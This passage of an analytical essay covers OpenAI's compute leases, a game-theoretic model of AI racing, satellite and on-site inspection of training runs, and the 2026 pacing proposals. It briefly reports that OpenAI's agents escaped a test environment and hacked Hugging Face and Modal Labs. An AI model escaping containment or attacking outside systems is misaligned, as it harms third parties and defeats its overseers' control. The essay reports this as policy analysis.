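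Nothing comparable has appeared in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chip export controls are an obvious reason. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so it could omit a smaller developer, but a new company with a campus the size of Abilene would be hard to overlook.

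## What do OpenAI's compute commitments mean for racing and safety?

OpenAI could slow down for weeks or months under its compute commitments, but a pause of several years would be very hard to pay for. The commitments' effect on the race between developers is harder to judge, because it isn't obvious that a race with fewer developers would be safer.

### A model of the race

The number of developers matters because precautions take time. A developer that tests a new model for three months may lose to one that tests for three weeks, and if everybody expects this, everybody tests less than they would like. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a small game:

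1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

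Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

s × e ÷ µ = 1/n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

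With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5 and the chance rises to 80%. Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so these figures aren't forecasts. The table applies the formulas to the case above and to a milder one, in which skill counts for more and the teams dislike losing half as much.

| Setting | What teams know | Risk, two teams | Risk, five teams |
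|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Their own capability | 3% | 1% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes things worse, except in the fifth row, where only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

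Real developers are probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is known, since they can test each other's released models and read estimates of each other's compute. In that case, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the top two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3. If they are 0.8 and 0.75, it chooses 0.05. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were within about 10% of each other in compute at the end of 2025, which would leave the leader little room for precautions if compute alone determined capability.

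Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. In the no-information case with µ = 1, going from five teams to three lowers the risk from 80% to 67%, while keeping all five and halving enmity (e) lowers it to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, which is roughly the approach of the 2026 pacing proposals.

### Where real developers break the assumptions

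The game has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release a new model every few months and several of them make money. If small accidents come first, developers can therefore learn from them before a large one, which would make the real race less dangerous than the game.

The game also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Most of the immediate harm fell on those two companies and on OpenAI's reputation, while rival developers could carry on. If outsiders bear much of the harm from an accident, a developer has less reason to be careful than it does in the game.

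The game assigns capability at random, but OpenAI is trying to buy it through Stargate. A developer that can buy speed has less need to skimp on tests, though its rivals can buy speed too.

Under standard investment theory, it is better to wait when outcomes are volatile and mistakes are expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a large enough first-mover advantage removes the value of waiting, so the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing benefits the racers, because they may overestimate the prize and because racing makes their opponents more likely to race. Much therefore depends on how large the first-mover advantage is. Anthropic's rise with much less compute than OpenAI suggests that, so far, a company has been able to do well without being first.

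### Fewer developers, or larger ones

Stargate could reduce the number of developers if OpenAI's contracts left the others short of compute. Armstrong and colleagues make the best case for welcoming that, since they consider encouraging teams to merge the most helpful way to reduce their number. But going from five developers to four only lowers the risk from 80% to 75% in the simplest version of their game. A wide lead would help more if the leader gave up some of it to take precautions. OpenAI plans to keep its lead instead, writing in an August 2026 announcement that it expected the Ohio capacity to help it "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory".

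The best reply is about the power a single leading developer would hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". His reasons are that these companies control large data centres, train the frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. A government or customer that distrusts one of five similarly strong developers can turn to another, but has no alternative if there is only one. The race game misses this problem because it includes only the teams, not the public, and counts a safe AI as a success whatever its owner does with it. A five-point reduction in risk in a stylised game doesn't seem worth that loss of choice.

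If rivals match OpenAI instead, many competitors stay in the race, each with more compute. Giving every team the same extra capability has no effect in the game, because the gaps between teams don't change, but in reality it leaves safety researchers and governments less time to prepare.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still sees a benefit in strong competitors. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He acknowledges that this approach works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

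Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is then running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing others into both. If a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei says, the first race is hard to justify as a way to set one. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's idea of the top falls far short of what is needed. The race to the top could plausibly draw competitors into practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but it is much less likely to persuade one to wait a year.

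Neither outcome has arrived in full. OpenAI's contracts haven't shut out its established rivals, and most of the rivals' building began before the launch.

### Do the leases push OpenAI to release sooner?

OpenAI owes the same rent for its compute whether it releases a model in March or in June, so the rent is a reason to release sooner only if OpenAI needs revenue from the model to pay it.

PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, argued in April that OpenAI's revenue can fall but its infrastructure commitments "do not flex downward". It counted over $1.15 trillion of these commitments and estimated that OpenAI would owe Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI's own projection of its net revenue for that year.

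The July 2026 investor presentation that gave the $856 billion compute figure also projected a cash burn of $278 billion, according to Stan. If both figures cover the same years, customers have to pay for at least $578 billion of the compute, plus all of OpenAI's other costs. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has claimed a direct relationship between computing power and revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. A company that believes this will find it hard to hold back a finished model.

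OpenAI says in its defence that customers already want more than it can supply. "Every dollar we invest in AI infrastructure" goes to serving them, a spokesman said in a reply that Fortune (2025) printed. If that's right, the chips can pay for themselves by running existing models, and delaying a new model costs less than it seems. But the same article reports that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for unforeseen demand from future products and research. Today's customers don't need that capacity, so only new products can pay for it.

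OpenAI's rent in Ohio starts only when a building is finished. This protects OpenAI if the builders are late, but not if it wants to slow down. SB Energy has a strong incentive to finish on time.

The delivery terms delay the pressure on OpenAI. At the end of March 2026, it had no debt, less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and about $665 billion of purchase commitments that don't count as debt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Most of the Stargate campuses reach full size in 2028. Slowing down in 2026 would therefore cost OpenAI much less than slowing down in 2029.

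Lenders and analysts provide some evidence of how firm OpenAI's compute commitments are. Lenders refused to finance data centres that OpenAI would own, evidently because they doubted its ability to pay. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). OpenAI has made no public filing of its own, so outsiders have no audited list of what it owes and when.

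None of this shows that OpenAI has rushed a particular model to pay for its compute. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, which is one good piece of evidence against the strongest version of the argument.

The commitments may affect politics more than OpenAI's release schedule. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Oracle, SoftBank and Nvidia would all lose from a long slowdown, and they will probably tell governments so.

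### What inspectors could check

The gigawatt campuses best suited to large training runs are hard to hide. Epoch AI could tell from a June 2026 satellite image that nobody was training models at the New Mexico site yet. A government that wanted to limit large training runs would have fairly few sites to inspect.

But inspectors also have less time to catch a violation at a larger site. Suppose, for illustration, that governments capped training runs at 10²⁷ operations, about 17 times the compute needed to train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the start of this history. At a third of peak speed, Abilene would reach the cap in about 17 days. The New Mexico campus, with a projected 5.1 million H100e, would reach it in three and a half days. Annual inspections would easily miss runs that short, so inspectors would need a permanent presence or tamper-proof records of what the chips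 had done.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to check, though less so if each site is large. If the New Mexico campus were split into ten equal sites, each would still draw 175 megawatts, more than a single building at Abilene does, and would show up in satellite images. But each site would hold records of only a tenth of the run, so inspectors would have to combine records from all ten, perhaps from several owners. Hundreds of small sites would be far harder to tell apart from ordinary data centres, but slow connections between them would make training less efficient.

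Data centers abroad are also harder to inspect, because inspectors need the host country's permission. The American government has some leverage in Abu Dhabi through its export conditions, but any facilities the Emirates built underground or inside mountains would be hidden from satellites.

The most serious gap is that outsiders can't tell whether a campus is running thousands of AI agents on AI research or answering customers' questions. OpenAI also used more compute for experiments in 2024 than for final training runs. Limits on giant training runs are relatively easy to check from buildings and power, but checking limits on AI improving AI requires somebody inside the company. By 2026, the laboratories were discussing the second kind of limit.

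### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in R&D World). On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later and were not yet calling for a slowdown. They also said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing alone, much as in the race game.

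Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6–12 months. The essay proposes three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have.
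- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. They could see what satellites can't, such as which jobs are running and which model is helping with the research. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step alone and that Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) was more sceptical of the motives, suggesting that a race to spend billions on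 the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a "speed limit," a wait of 60–90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors at least didn't punish a short delay.

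Critics thought this was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. The main disagreement is over how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

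### Would the contracts allow a pause?

The known contracts require OpenAI to pay for compute, but none of their published terms require it to train anything. A 90-day speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes would leave no chips idle, because OpenAI could keep using them to serve customers and do research with older models.

Stopping all research and training would cost more. OpenAI used about half of its compute for them in 2025. If the same split applied to the Oracle contract at its average rate, OpenAI would pay about $7.5 billion for idle chips during a 90-day halt, and $30 billion over a year. The yearly figure exceeds the company's annualised revenue in March 2026. OpenAI could recover some of the money by using the chips to serve customers, for as long as demand exceeded supply and older models still sold.

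In a halt of several years, it would matter whether OpenAI can cancel its compute contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's $730 billion in signed contracts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can cancel them. OpenAI can apparently terminate leases at PORTS-Pike under some conditions, because Nvidia's guarantee there ends if OpenAI terminates a lease "in accordance with its terms", according to a filing quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Those terms aren't public.

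Anthropic looks more tightly bound than OpenAI on paper. AIStockWire counts $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft owed whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic can end those three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, but choosing to train more slowly wouldn't give it grounds to do so. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that, beyond the evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

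An industry-wide pause in training would remove the fear of losing to a rival, but it would also ease the compute shortage, and rents would probably fall. Moerdler expects neoclouds, the companies that mainly rent out compute, to be the most exposed because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand. OpenAI would then be in a strong position to ask for lower rent, which would shift much of the cost of the pause to the neoclouds, SB Energy and their lenders.
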